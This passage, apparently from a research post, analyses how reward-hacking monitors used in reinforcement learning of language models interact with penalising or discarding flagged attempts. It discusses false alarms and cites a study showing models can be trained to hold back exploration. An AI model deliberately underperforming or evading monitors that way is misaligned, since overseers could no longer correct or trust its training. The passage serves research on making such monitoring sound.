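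Suppose a group contains a usual success, an unusual success that the monitor wrongly flags, and two failures. With a penalty of 3, the credits are +2.25 for the usual success and −0.75 for each of the others, so training treats the unusual success like a failure. With discarding, the usual success gets +2, the failures get −1 each and the unusual success gets no update. The unusual solution fares better under discarding but still falls behind the usual one.

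Rare solutions tend to fall behind even without a monitor. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if it was already common, and that it then gains more. This is partly due to chance, since a solution that the model produces 20% of the time turns up in 97% of groups of 16 attempts, while one that it produces 1% of the time turns up in only 15%. A monitor's false alarms further reduce the rare solution's chances of being reinforced. In the text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, half of the runs learned a rare move when about 35 groups were expected to contain a success. If a monitor discarded 48% of those successes at random, the model would need about 67 such groups to have the same chance of learning the move.

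Systematic false alarms are much worse than random ones. Suppose 2% of honest solutions use an unusual method, and the monitor flags all of those and no other honest ones. Its false-alarm rate is only 2%, but training never rewards the unusual method.

When the flags are correct, penalising attempts may preserve more variety than discarding them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones separately. Rewarding right answers alone improved first attempts but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts. Penalising wrong answers alone preserved that range, because the probability taken from them went to the model's other candidate answers. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirmed the difference in variety but found that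 using only one kind of feedback harmed reasoning. Neither study involved monitors, but penalising a real hack should also shift probability to other answers. Penalising an unusual honest solution, however, removes some of the variety that penalties are supposed to protect.

Discarding should also make these mistakes easier to find. Under a penalty, the model gradually stops producing whatever the monitor flags, whether or not the flag is correct, as in the run where the flags fell from 60% to almost none. Discarding doesn't directly discourage flagged answers, so more of them should keep appearing, and people can read a sample and correct the monitor. However, they can do this only for solutions the model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can train a model to hold back its exploration, and every filter described so far assumes that the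 model doesn't do this.
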